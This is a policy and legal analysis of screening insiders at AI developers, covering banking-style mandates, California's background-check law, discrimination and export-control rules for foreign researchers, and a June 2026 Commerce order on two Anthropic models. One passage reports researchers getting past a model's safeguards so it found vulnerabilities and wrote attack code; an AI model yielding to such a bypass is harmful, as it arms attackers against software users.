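The most practical benefit is access to FBI records. Brokerages send fingerprints to the FBI, which an SEC filing notes is in practice the Attorney General's designee. A separate 1972 law, rather than Section 19 itself, lets the FBI share its records with insured banks. An AI developer has no comparable authority for its ordinary commercial staff and has to assemble a record from courts and commercial databases. Commenters on the FDIC's rule complained that commercial reports tend to omit the date of the misconduct. FBI records also have gaps, particularly for crimes committed abroad.

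A mandate also applies to every competitor at once. If only one developer requires fingerprinting, it may lose candidates to competitors. If the law required it, a researcher who objected would have to leave the industry or the country to avoid it.

The securities industry also has a central database of Forms U4 and U5, which FINRA and state regulators use and the public can partly see through BrokerCheck. A broker dismissed for forging a signature therefore cannot hide the dismissal by leaving the job off her CV. AI developers have no such database. If one developer dismissed an engineer for copying files, another she applied to might learn only her dates of employment, because many employers fear that a frank reference will lead to a defamation claim. New York's highest court addressed this fear for brokerages in 2007, when it ruled that employers have absolute privilege against defamation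 claims for what they write on Form U5.

If a rejected applicant sues, a bank can cite the statutory hiring ban as a defence only if the ban covers that applicant. Seyfarth's *FDIC's New Regulations Align with the Fair Hiring in Banking Act's Amendments* (2024), a law firm's note, says that the 2022 Act significantly narrowed the crimes for which a bank can reject an applicant outright. A bank may still reject someone over any other conviction, but it has to justify the decision under ordinary employment law, as an AI developer does now.

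### Whether the mandates would stop an AI insider

Banks and securities firms screen for past dishonesty, but a carefully chosen infiltrator, or an employee recruited by an outside group years after being hired, may have none on record. The engineer from earlier sections, who has an old bankruptcy and a brother in a foreign ministry, could join a bank without the FDIC's consent. A brokerage would learn about the bankruptcy from Form U4, but the form has no question about foreign relatives.

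The bars do not fit even known kinds of technology theft very well. Stealing trade secrets probably counts as a crime of dishonesty under section 19, since it means wrongfully taking someone else's property, but it is not on the list of crimes that carry the ten-year minimum. A person who stole a rival's source code eight years ago could therefore join a bank without asking the FDIC, while someone who laundered money back then would have to ask.

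It is also unclear how well the mandates work in finance. One commenter asked the FDIC to collect data on bank employees who reoffend, now that the bar exempts many older offences. The FDIC declined because it thought that collecting the data from thousands of banks would be impracticable and that the burden on them would outweigh the benefit. This was a missed opportunity, because the 2022 Act made a large group of people eligible at once. Comparing their later conduct with that of other new hires would have shown whether the old bar had prevented theft or had only excluded people who were no more likely to steal than anyone else hired.

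In research on financial advisers, past misconduct predicted future misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses public records of US advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which in this study includes settled customer disputes and regulatory penalties as well as crimes. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

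These results support keeping a shared record but do not show that the mandates reduce misconduct. All the advisers had passed the required checks, so the study has no unscreened group for comparison. The rehiring also shows that a record has little effect if employers are free to ignore it, as some evidently do.

If the 7% of advisers with misconduct records offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new cases, so a stricter rule that excluded all of them would prevent at most about that share. People with clean records commit the other 65%. The limit is probably lower for AI developers, because an adviser can build up a record by mistreating one client after another, while someone who steals model weights may need to do it only once.

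A ban based on criminal records, copied from banking, would therefore keep few dangerous people out of AI developers. The shared record of departures looks more useful because it could identify people who broke security rules at another developer but were never prosecuted.

### Clauses for an AI statute

A similar statute for AI developers would first have to define which employers and positions it covers. It could apply to the large developers that California's SB 53 already regulates, and cover anyone at those companies who can read, copy or change unreleased weights or give others that access. It should expressly include contractors and the staff of foreign affiliates. Other positions would be exempt if the company filed a notice like the one in Rule 17f-2. Research leads who know several projects in detail are harder to classify, and the statute would probably have to let a regulator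 add such positions later.

The next clause would authorise fingerprint checks against FBI records, limit the use of the results to decisions about access, and let candidates see and correct them. Employers would have to finish the check before granting access, but the person could start other work before then.

The disqualifying offences for AI developers should differ from those in banking. The list would put espionage, theft of trade secrets, computer intrusion and deliberate export violations first, and would leave out shoplifting. Each disqualification would need a time limit, and someone would need the power to make exceptions. Neither the FDIC nor FINRA has an obvious counterpart in AI, so Congress would have to create a body or give the job to an existing agency. Applicants would need written reasons, a hearing, and a deadline for the decision, since a researcher cannot wait a year.

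A further clause would require developers to report why people with privileged access left, and protect honest reports from defamation claims. This is the most valuable provision and the most dangerous. Few companies train frontier models, so one damaging report could end a career, and a company might use a report against an employee who had complained about safety. Immunity should therefore not cover reports that the employer knows to be false. The employee should be able to see the report, add a reply, and quickly challenge it before someone outside the company.

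The statute would also have to make obeying the bar a defence to a hiring claim, but only when the bar was the reason for the rejection. Without that limit, a company could cite national security whenever it turned down a candidate with a foreign name.

Penalties should fall mainly on developers that grant access without a check. The regulator should also publish how many people companies checked, how many they rejected, and how many they later found to have misused access. The FDIC's reason for not collecting such data would be weak here, because the regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen companies. But so few companies would produce few cases, and it might take many years to learn much from them.

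Opponents could reasonably argue that a statutory minimum would become the maximum, and that developers would fingerprint their engineers and call them vetted. This is a real risk because fingerprinting costs less than an interview. Lawmakers could reduce it by making the check a condition of access and leaving in place any separate duty to protect the weights.

### Developers, defence contractors and financial firms compared

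The entries for developers describe US law and what the companies have published, so an individual company may do more in private.

| | AI developers | Defence contractors | Banks and securities firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to screen | No general federal duty; company policy | Required for access to classified information | Required by section 19 for banks, and by the Exchange Act and FINRA rules for securities firms |
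| Depth | Mostly undisclosed | Questionnaire and record checks; interviews normally added for Top Secret | Mainly criminal and disciplinary history; wider inquiry for registered securities staff |
| Data access | Public and commercial records, within employment law | Government investigators can use criminal and intelligence records | FBI criminal records; shared employment and disciplinary records for securities staff |
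| Repetition | No interval published by the main developers | Continuous vetting while the clearance lasts | No fixed interval for fingerprinting; registered securities staff must update Form U4 |
| Appeal | No special right of appeal | Written reasons and a hearing before an administrative judge | FDIC hearing for banks; FINRA proceeding and SEC review for securities firms |
| Public reporting | Security frameworks under SB 53, which need not mention background checks | Waiting times and backlog, but no denial rate in the government's quarterly reports | FDIC figures on consent decisions, and BrokerCheck for individual brokers; no FDIC data on reoffending |

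## What a private employer may investigate, and what it must tell the candidate

Without a statute authorizing fingerprint checks, a developer must rely on what a candidate tells it, what other people will confirm, and what it can look up or buy. In California, the candidate has a right to see much of what an outside firm reports about her.

### What a developer can look up or buy

For an ordinary check, the company or a firm it hires can:

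- examine identity documents and confirm degrees with universities
- ask earlier employers about dates, job titles and, if they will answer, reasons for leaving
- search court records for convictions, lawsuits, judgments and bankruptcies
- compare the candidate's name with the government's published sanctions and export-restriction lists
- interview referees, and ask the candidate about outside work, debts and foreign contacts, within the limits of discrimination law

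California restricts some of these checks. Most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and they must then consider how the offence bears on the job. They may use credit reports only for certain jobs. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites the exceptions, including one for jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover anyone who can copy model weights. Employers may read a candidate's public posts but may not ask for her social-media passwords or make her open private accounts.

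Commercial analysis of foreign ties goes further. According to Strider's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company builds its database from public sources such as CVs, patents, scientific papers, company records and announcements from talent programmes. Customers can submit a name or CV and receive a profile with "risk signals", such as a past connection to a defence university. They can also commission a multi-page report on one person.

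This data mostly covers professional and academic history, and Strider does not crawl Facebook or LinkedIn. A search on the engineer from earlier sections might find a paper she co-wrote with someone at a military laboratory. It would probably miss her brother at the foreign ministry unless the two had published or done business together. The developer would more likely learn about him by asking her.

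### What stays out of reach

An AI developer generally cannot get the FBI records that banks receive, or search intelligence files. Tom Lyons writes in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that no private company can access the resources of the FBI, the National Security Agency or the Director of National Intelligence. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage.

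Some foreign countries keep poor records or will not release them to a private employer, and a government placing an agent can supply whatever documents the agent needs. Lyons adds that a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme affiliated with the Chinese military.

Commercial analysis is therefore best at finding ties that nobody tried to hide. It easily flags researchers who published openly with a Chinese university, who are usually harmless, but it may miss secret payments because they can leave no trace online. A flag is mainly a reason to ask the candidate about the tie, and a report without flags is only weak evidence of loyalty.

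Lyons proposes a public register that would reveal some of these ties. Any entity operating in the United States with material support from a country of concern would have to disclose that support, including any officer's or key employee's participation in a foreign talent programme. A developer could then look up a candidate's previous employer, but would not find participation that the candidate had hidden from that employer.

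### California's rules, applied to one candidate

Suppose a developer wants to make our engineer a custodian of its model weights and hires an investigation firm to look into her finances and foreign ties. The California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (ICRAA) regulates reports that outside firms sell about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living."

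The developer must first give her a written disclosure in a document that contains nothing else. The disclosure must name the firm, state that the report is for employment, and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, guidance for California employers, adds that the disclosure must tell her she can view the firm's file on her and get a copy. The developer would thus have to tell her that the firm will examine her foreign affiliations. The Act does not appear to require the developer to list the databases the firm will search or the affiliations that would cause concern.

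She then has to authorise the report in writing. If she refuses, the developer cannot order the report, though it can presumably give the role to someone else. The developer cannot ask her to waive her rights under the Act, because any such waiver is void.

The Act also limits what the firm may report. It can report her bankruptcy from eight years ago, because the limit for bankruptcies is ten years. For most other adverse information, including convictions, the limit is seven. If a former colleague says something damaging about her in an interview, the firm must try to confirm it with a second person who has direct knowledge, unless the colleague is the best possible source.

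If she has ticked a box asking for a copy of the report, the developer must send it within three business days of receiving it. The firm can withhold the colleague's identity unless she sues. If she disputes a finding, the firm has to reinvestigate for free, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If they still disagree, she can add a short statement to the file.

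If the developer turns the candidate down, it must tell her so and identify the firm that wrote the report. A company that breaks these rules owes her $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus her legal costs. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful or grossly negligent. The sum is small compared with the value of a frontier model, but a developer that ignored the rules as a matter of policy would risk punitive damages.

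The same procedure applies to reports for promotion, reassignment or retention. A developer that pays an outside firm to re-check its custodians every 13 months, as the SL5 Standard calls for, needs valid disclosures and authorisations for those checks too.

### Whether the Act prevents counterintelligence checks

Lyons told the senators that ICRAA in effect prevents these assessments, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the Act and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence.

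He does not specify the harm, but an infiltrator who reads which ties an investigator found could work out which ones the investigator missed, and her handlers could use that to prepare the next applicant. If she applied under a stolen identity, the copy may go to her rather than to the victim. California's legislature, however, justified giving people copies partly as a way for them to discover that someone had misused their identity.

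Still, Lyons overstates what the Act does. It does not forbid any check on foreign ties, and he names no company that abandoned one because of it. The Act applies mainly to reports from outside firms, and a developer can do much of the checking itself. Section 1786.55 of the California Civil Code exempts an employer's own reference checks and background investigations, except for searches of certain public records.

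| Inquiry | What ICRAA requires |
|---|---|
| Report from an outside firm | Disclosure, written authorisation, and a copy if the candidate asks for one |
| The developer's own search of arrest, court, judgment or tax-lien records | A copy within seven days unless she waives it; always a copy if the record counts against her |
| The developer's own reading of papers and patents, and its calls to referees | Nothing |
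| Outside report on someone suspected of misconduct | No advance disclosure, authorisation or routine copy; some duties remain if the employer acts on the report |

A developer with its own analysts could therefore read the engineer's publications, call her former colleagues and write a confidential assessment, and ICRAA would not entitle her to see it. If the analysts also got her bankruptcy file from the court, the developer would have to give her a copy unless she had waived her right to one. If it rejected her because of the file, section 1786.53 of the California Civil Code would entitle her to a copy despite the waiver. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover in-house searches, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). California's general privacy law might still entitle her to part of the assessment because, with some exceptions, it lets job applicants ask large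 companies what personal information the companies hold about them.

So the burden falls most heavily on smaller developers, which are more likely to buy a report than to employ people who can write one. A large developer loses some convenience and outside expertise, but it can still investigate candidates itself.

The exception for misconduct would let a developer secretly obtain an outside report on an employee it suspects of copying files. It would not cover a routine check on every candidate with relatives abroad, because having relatives abroad is not misconduct, even if they work for a foreign government.

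### Searches of commercial databases

The law is less clear when a developer looks up a candidate's name in a service like Strider's. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* explains that a firm that supplies information about people for hiring decisions can fall under the federal Act even if it doesn't consider itself a reporting agency. California's definition is also broad, covering information obtained "through any means". But a court would have to decide whether, for example, a link to a defence university is a "personal characteristic".

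Strider's user agreement makes the customer solely responsible for any notices and consents its use requires, and for the customer's own decisions. Search results are confidential, but the agreement permits legally required disclosure, so a developer could not cite the contract to withhold a copy that the law requires it to give the engineer.

Other suppliers prohibit this use altogether. In its terms for one of its data services, TransUnion states that the service does not provide consumer reports and prohibits customers from using it as a factor in employment decisions. A security team that already subscribes to such a service for fraud investigations would break the contract by using it to screen job candidates.

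A pending lawsuit could clarify how the federal Act treats profiles built from scraped data. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* allege that Eightfold's hiring platform scraped data on more than a billion workers and ranked applicants without making the disclosures the Act requires. Eightfold denies the allegations. Until the courts decide, a cautious developer would get the candidate's written authorisation before running the search.

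### The federal national-security exception

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject a candidate even partly because of a background report from an outside company must first give the candidate a copy of the report and a summary of their rights.

The Act has a national-security exception to this duty, in section 604(b)(4), but private employers cannot use it. The exception applies when a federal agency is investigating whether someone is eligible for access to classified information, or whether such information has been lost. The head of the agency must find in writing that giving notice would cause a harm listed in the Act, such as endangering someone's safety or compromising classified information. An AI developer has no authority to make that finding, and its commercial weights are not classified.

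Overriding only ICRAA would therefore not achieve what Lyons wants. A candidate whom the developer cleared might never see her report, but one it meant to reject because of the report, such as a suspected infiltrator, would still receive it before being rejected. Congress would have to change the federal Act as well.

### Why the candidate should see the report

Checks on foreign ties are prone to mistaken identity. Many people share a name, and the same name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, so a check may treat two people as one or one person as two. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, a credit bureau using software that compared only first and last names had flagged thousands of people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

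Even an accurate finding can mislead a developer about what the candidate knew. Lyons himself says that researchers recruited through talent programmes frequently do not know that the Chinese government is behind the sponsoring organisation, because the approach looks like an ordinary conference invitation or visiting post. A candidate recruited this way could explain what happened and help the developer recognise similar approaches, but only if the developer tells her what it found.

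A rejected candidate is often the only person who knows that an entry in the report is about someone else. Even the security clearance process lets contractors' employees respond to the case against them, though the government can withhold classified details. There is less reason to keep a private report secret when it is compiled mostly from public sources.

### Narrow federal pre-emption

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a narrower change than Lyons does. Congress would override procedural requirements in ICRAA and similar state laws only for defined, sensitive AI roles. The article also suggests that the government could hold the sensitive findings itself, which a later section covers.

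Limiting the roles covered is sensible because it would keep a company from running secret checks on its sales staff. But disclosing a check and asking for authorisation tell a candidate little, since anyone applying for access to model weights should expect a check. The requirement to give the candidate a copy of the report raises a harder question, which Congress could address without abolishing the requirement. For instance, it could let a developer withhold a particular finding if the developer gave the candidate a summary specific enough to answer and let an independent reviewer see the full report.

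The seven-year limit may be a bigger obstacle to catching infiltrators than the requirement to give the candidate a copy of the report. If a foreign military laboratory had paid the engineer but stopped nine years ago, the outside firm could not report the payments, even with proof. The comparable federal limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, but California's applies at any salary. A federal law that pre-empted only state procedural rules would probably leave California's limit in place.

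ICRAA lifts the limit when a government regulator explicitly requires an employer to check for older records. A federal screening rule for people with access to model weights could therefore let employers check those records without overriding the candidate's right to see the report.

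## Screening foreign-national researchers

Foreign ties are among the hardest things for a private company to check, and much of the AI workforce has them. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad or had studied there. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which tracks authors at the top AI conferences. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences, 38% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at US institutions.

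These figures cover birthplace and education, whereas the legal rules mostly depend on citizenship and immigration status. Many of the researchers CSET counted have since become citizens, and some were Americans who had studied overseas. The developers do not publish figures for their own staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national-security team, said at an event on Capitol Hill that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens and that some were citizens of China. She added that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Infobae's Spanish version of the Washington Post's account gives no percentage for OpenAI's staff.

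Export law penalises developers for letting some foreign-national researchers see controlled technology, but developers also face penalties under discrimination law if they exclude researchers because of where they come from.

### What discrimination law forbids

The most specific rule is 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of federal immigration law. It forbids employers with at least four staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, recruiting or firing. The rule protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years of residence. The rule doesn't protect people on temporary work visas such as the H-1B. When two candidates are equally qualified, an employer may prefer the citizen.

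An employer may also insist on citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Defence contractors rely on this exception when they hire only citizens for classified work. A company's own security policy does not qualify, and neither does a voluntary standard such as SL5. So a developer that reserves its weight-custodian jobs for citizens because it thinks this is prudent is probably breaking the law.

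Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. It protects visa holders as well as citizens. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that citizenship differs from national origin, but that a citizenship rule is still unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Title VII's national-security exception applies when a job is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the candidate has not met that requirement. The exception covers the security clearance system but not a developer's own vetting scheme.

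Section 1981, a civil-rights statute from just after the Civil War, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts. It covers discrimination based on race and ancestry. Some federal courts also apply it to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens, though at least one appeals court has refused to. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California let a US citizen sue Meta under the same statute for allegedly preferring visa holders. Section 1981 has no cap on damages, unlike Title VII, which caps some kinds.

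California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also forbids discrimination based on national origin and ancestry, with an exception for "applicable security regulations established by the United States or the State of California". A company's own security rules don't qualify, so the state exception is about as narrow as the federal ones.

These laws also differ in the decisions they cover. Section 1324b covers hiring and firing, so it probably does not apply when a developer hires a permanent resident but denies her access to the weights. Title VII, section 1981 and the California act also cover working conditions. If a developer keeps an engineer off its most important project because her parents are Chinese, she could sue under any of these three laws even though she still has her job and salary.

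### Who counts as a foreign person under export law

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its San Francisco office, the deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to that person's country. Showing the person a document or explaining its contents can count as a release.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. The regulations do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. A Chinese dissident with asylum can therefore see the same controlled technology as a citizen, while a British engineer on a work visa may need a licence. The export definition uses section 1324b's list of protected people, so an employer that reads both laws correctly will rarely find that they conflict.

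The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern military technology and are stricter than the BIS rules. Both define a foreign person similarly but treat people with several nationalities differently. BIS considers a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Just Security notes that the department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

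### How exporters have broken discrimination law

Companies that fear export penalties tend to exclude or question too many people. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about its export checks. The company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, although export law treats permanent residents like citizens. It had also combined its export check with the check that new employees may work in the United States. The law lets employees choose which valid documents to present for the work check.

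The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project involving military technical data. US arms export rules treat dual US citizens as US persons, so the firm could lawfully have assigned them to the project. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that specified applicants' citizenship status.

These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but a wilful export violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A cautious compliance officer therefore has good reason to exclude candidates when in doubt. Enforcement of section 1324b also depends on who runs the Justice Department. The department sued SpaceX in 2023 for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum, then dropped the case in 2025. Rejected candidates can still bring their own claims.

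The lesson from General Motors is to keep right-to-work and export-control records separate. The form employers use to verify the right to work already shows whether someone is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visa holder, but federal law restricts its use for other purposes. A developer therefore needs a separate export questionnaire. It should give this to everyone in the relevant jobs, including people with American names and accents, and ask only what export law requires.

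### The June 2026 letter on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Until June 2026, developers' main export-control concern was that a foreign employee might see a particular piece of controlled technology. The Commerce Department then required a licence for access to two whole models.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Their report reached the government.

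On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main order, reproduced in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting the models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, and expressly covered deemed exports. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

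Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. It called the reported bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

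Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The other was a rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

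BIS has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was prompted by a concern about Chinese and Russian spies, but its licence requirement also covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

The legal basis was also open to doubt. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the agency lacks that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the critics are right, the letter's legal basis was weakest for people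 who only typed questions into the model, a group that includes most of Anthropic's customers and probably many of its staff. The case for a deemed export would be stronger for an employee who could open the weights or the source code.

A second letter followed on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, for their foreign employees and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff were formally allowed to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which the company had made safe enough for the public.

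The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Spencer Fane lists the commitments that Lutnick recorded in return: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. None of these concerns vetting employees, which suggests that the order affected foreign staff because of a dispute over customers and safeguards, rather than any specific worry about the staff themselves.

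Even so, the government had shown that it could cut off a developer's foreign researchers within hours. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June.

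If a similar letter arrives, a developer will need to know within hours which employees are foreign persons in the legal sense. Anthropic's statement refers to "foreign nationals", which in ordinary speech includes permanent residents. Lutnick's letter used "foreign person", and if he meant the regulatory definition, permanent residents could have kept working. A company that suspended them anyway would have a weak defence, because the letter would not have required it.

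### Which controls on weights apply now

No entry on the Commerce Department's control list now covers AI model weights as such. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry, numbered 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published them. Exporting the covered weights anywhere in the world required a licence.

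Even that rule did not cover most of a developer's foreign staff. It exempted deemed exports to the "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, mostly close allies. A Chinese researcher with a permanent job at OpenAI could have worked on the weights without a licence. The letter of June 2026 was therefore stricter on employees than a regulation the same department had already abandoned as too burdensome.

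In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, including its control on weights. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS removed it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule is mainly about advanced chips and about data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

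A developer with foreign staff still faces three risks. BIS can send another letter, the company may hold other technology that is on the control list, and a model that is not itself controlled can produce controlled information in response to the right question. Just Security gives the example of testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A successful answer might be controlled technical data, released to whoever ran the test.

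### Technology control plans

Aerospace firms, chip makers and universities that work with controlled technology have long employed foreign nationals. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

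At an aircraft manufacturer, the plan might keep the drawings for one engine part on a restricted server and list the people who may open them. A log of opened files then shows who has seen the drawings. An AI model generates information on request, so there is no equivalent file to restrict. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs would deter misuse and give the company a record if it had to report a violation. They would also contain a lot about how honest employees work, so the company should decide in advance who may read them.

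Just Security would match the depth of vetting to the harm that a person's access could cause:

| Access | Vetting proposed in Just Security |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
| Using unreleased models, or running weapons or cyber tests | Review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

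This is considerably lighter than the SL5 Standard, which has a long disclosure form for every employee. It fits a developer whose main worry is export compliance, but a developer that expects a state to place agents in junior jobs would find the first row insufficient.

### Substantive contacts in place of nationality

The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from section 126.18 of the arms regulations. An employee has such contacts if she travels regularly to a country of concern, keeps in touch with its agents or nationals, has continuing business or financial ties there, or otherwise acts in a way that suggests she might divert technology. Nationality by itself does not prohibit access, but the section presumes a risk of diversion when an employee has these contacts.

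The State Department wrote this section for foreign companies that receive American military technology and employ people of several nationalities. A US developer cannot use it to avoid licence requirements for its own staff, but can apply its test, as Just Security suggests, to decisions that the law leaves to the company.

The test picks out different people than a nationality rule would. The engineer from earlier sections is a US citizen, so she would pass any citizenship check. But if the foreign ministry that employs her brother belongs to a country of concern, a contacts review should lead to questions about how often they speak and whether he knows what she works on. A Chinese citizen who left China at 17, has no close family there and has not been back might raise few concerns. Facts like these help a developer assess the risk of coercion better than citizenship does.

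But almost anyone who grew up in China has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, even if only through phone calls to their parents. A company that counted every such contact against a candidate would exclude mostly people of Chinese origin, and a rejected candidate could argue that the test was in effect a nationality bar. Under Title VII, the company would then have to show that the test was related to the job and necessary for the business.

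A developer can reduce this problem by asking everyone in the same job the same questions, including an American-born executive with an investment in Shenzhen. It should distinguish a weekly call to a parent from a paid post at a military university, and respond to the call by explaining how intelligence services put pressure on relatives. It should record why it restricted someone. If an outside firm does the background research, California's rules on disclosure and copies apply to the firm's report.

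The test relies heavily on what candidates disclose, and an infiltrator will not disclose contact with a handler. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump promised help with vetting, which could narrow this gap.

### Three candidates

Suppose three people apply to the same developer: a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, an Iranian citizen with permanent residence, and a person with two nationalities. The third case depends on whether one of those nationalities is American.

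| Candidate | Foreign person under export law? | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes | No, but protected from national-origin discrimination |
| Permanent resident, citizen of Iran | No | Yes, unless she missed the deadline to apply for citizenship |
| US citizen who is also a citizen of France | No | Yes |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly a citizen of China | Yes | No, but protected from national-origin discrimination |

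When a Chinese citizen wants to work on making training more efficient, the developer has to consider export law before she arrives, because the visa petition requires it to certify whether she will need a licence for the technology she will see. Model weights alone do not require one. If the job includes controlled technology, the developer must submit an individual application to BIS with her CV, and keep her away from that work until it gets an answer. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

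The developer should also keep the researcher out of tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, because the answers might fall under the arms export rules and the State Department would refuse a licence. She can still do the rest of her job. If she is to use unreleased models, she goes through the same contacts review as her colleagues.

Section 1324b does not stop a company from rejecting a researcher because she needs a visa. If the company then hires someone from another country, such as Germany, on the same visa for the same post, she has some basis for a national-origin claim.

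Export law does not restrict access for the Iranian citizen with permanent residence. The developer may show her anything it could show a U.S. citizen, except classified information. It may not ask her for an Iranian passport to complete its export check, a mistake General Motors made with permanent residents. If she becomes eligible for citizenship and does not apply by the deadline, she loses the protection of section 1324b. She is still not a "foreign person" under export law, however, so the developer still has no export-control reason to exclude her.

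Immigration status is a poor substitute for vetting. Permanent residents may have lived in the country for decades or for a few months, and export law treats both alike. According to Mint, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer arrested in the OpenAI conference-room case, is a lawful permanent resident. A bar on "foreign persons", as the export rules define the term, would not have applied to him.

A researcher with French and US citizenship is a US person under both sets of export rules, and the developer should treat them like any other US citizen. Clifford Chance paid a penalty partly for failing to do this. The researcher's second nationality may come up as one fact among several in a contacts review for the most sensitive posts.

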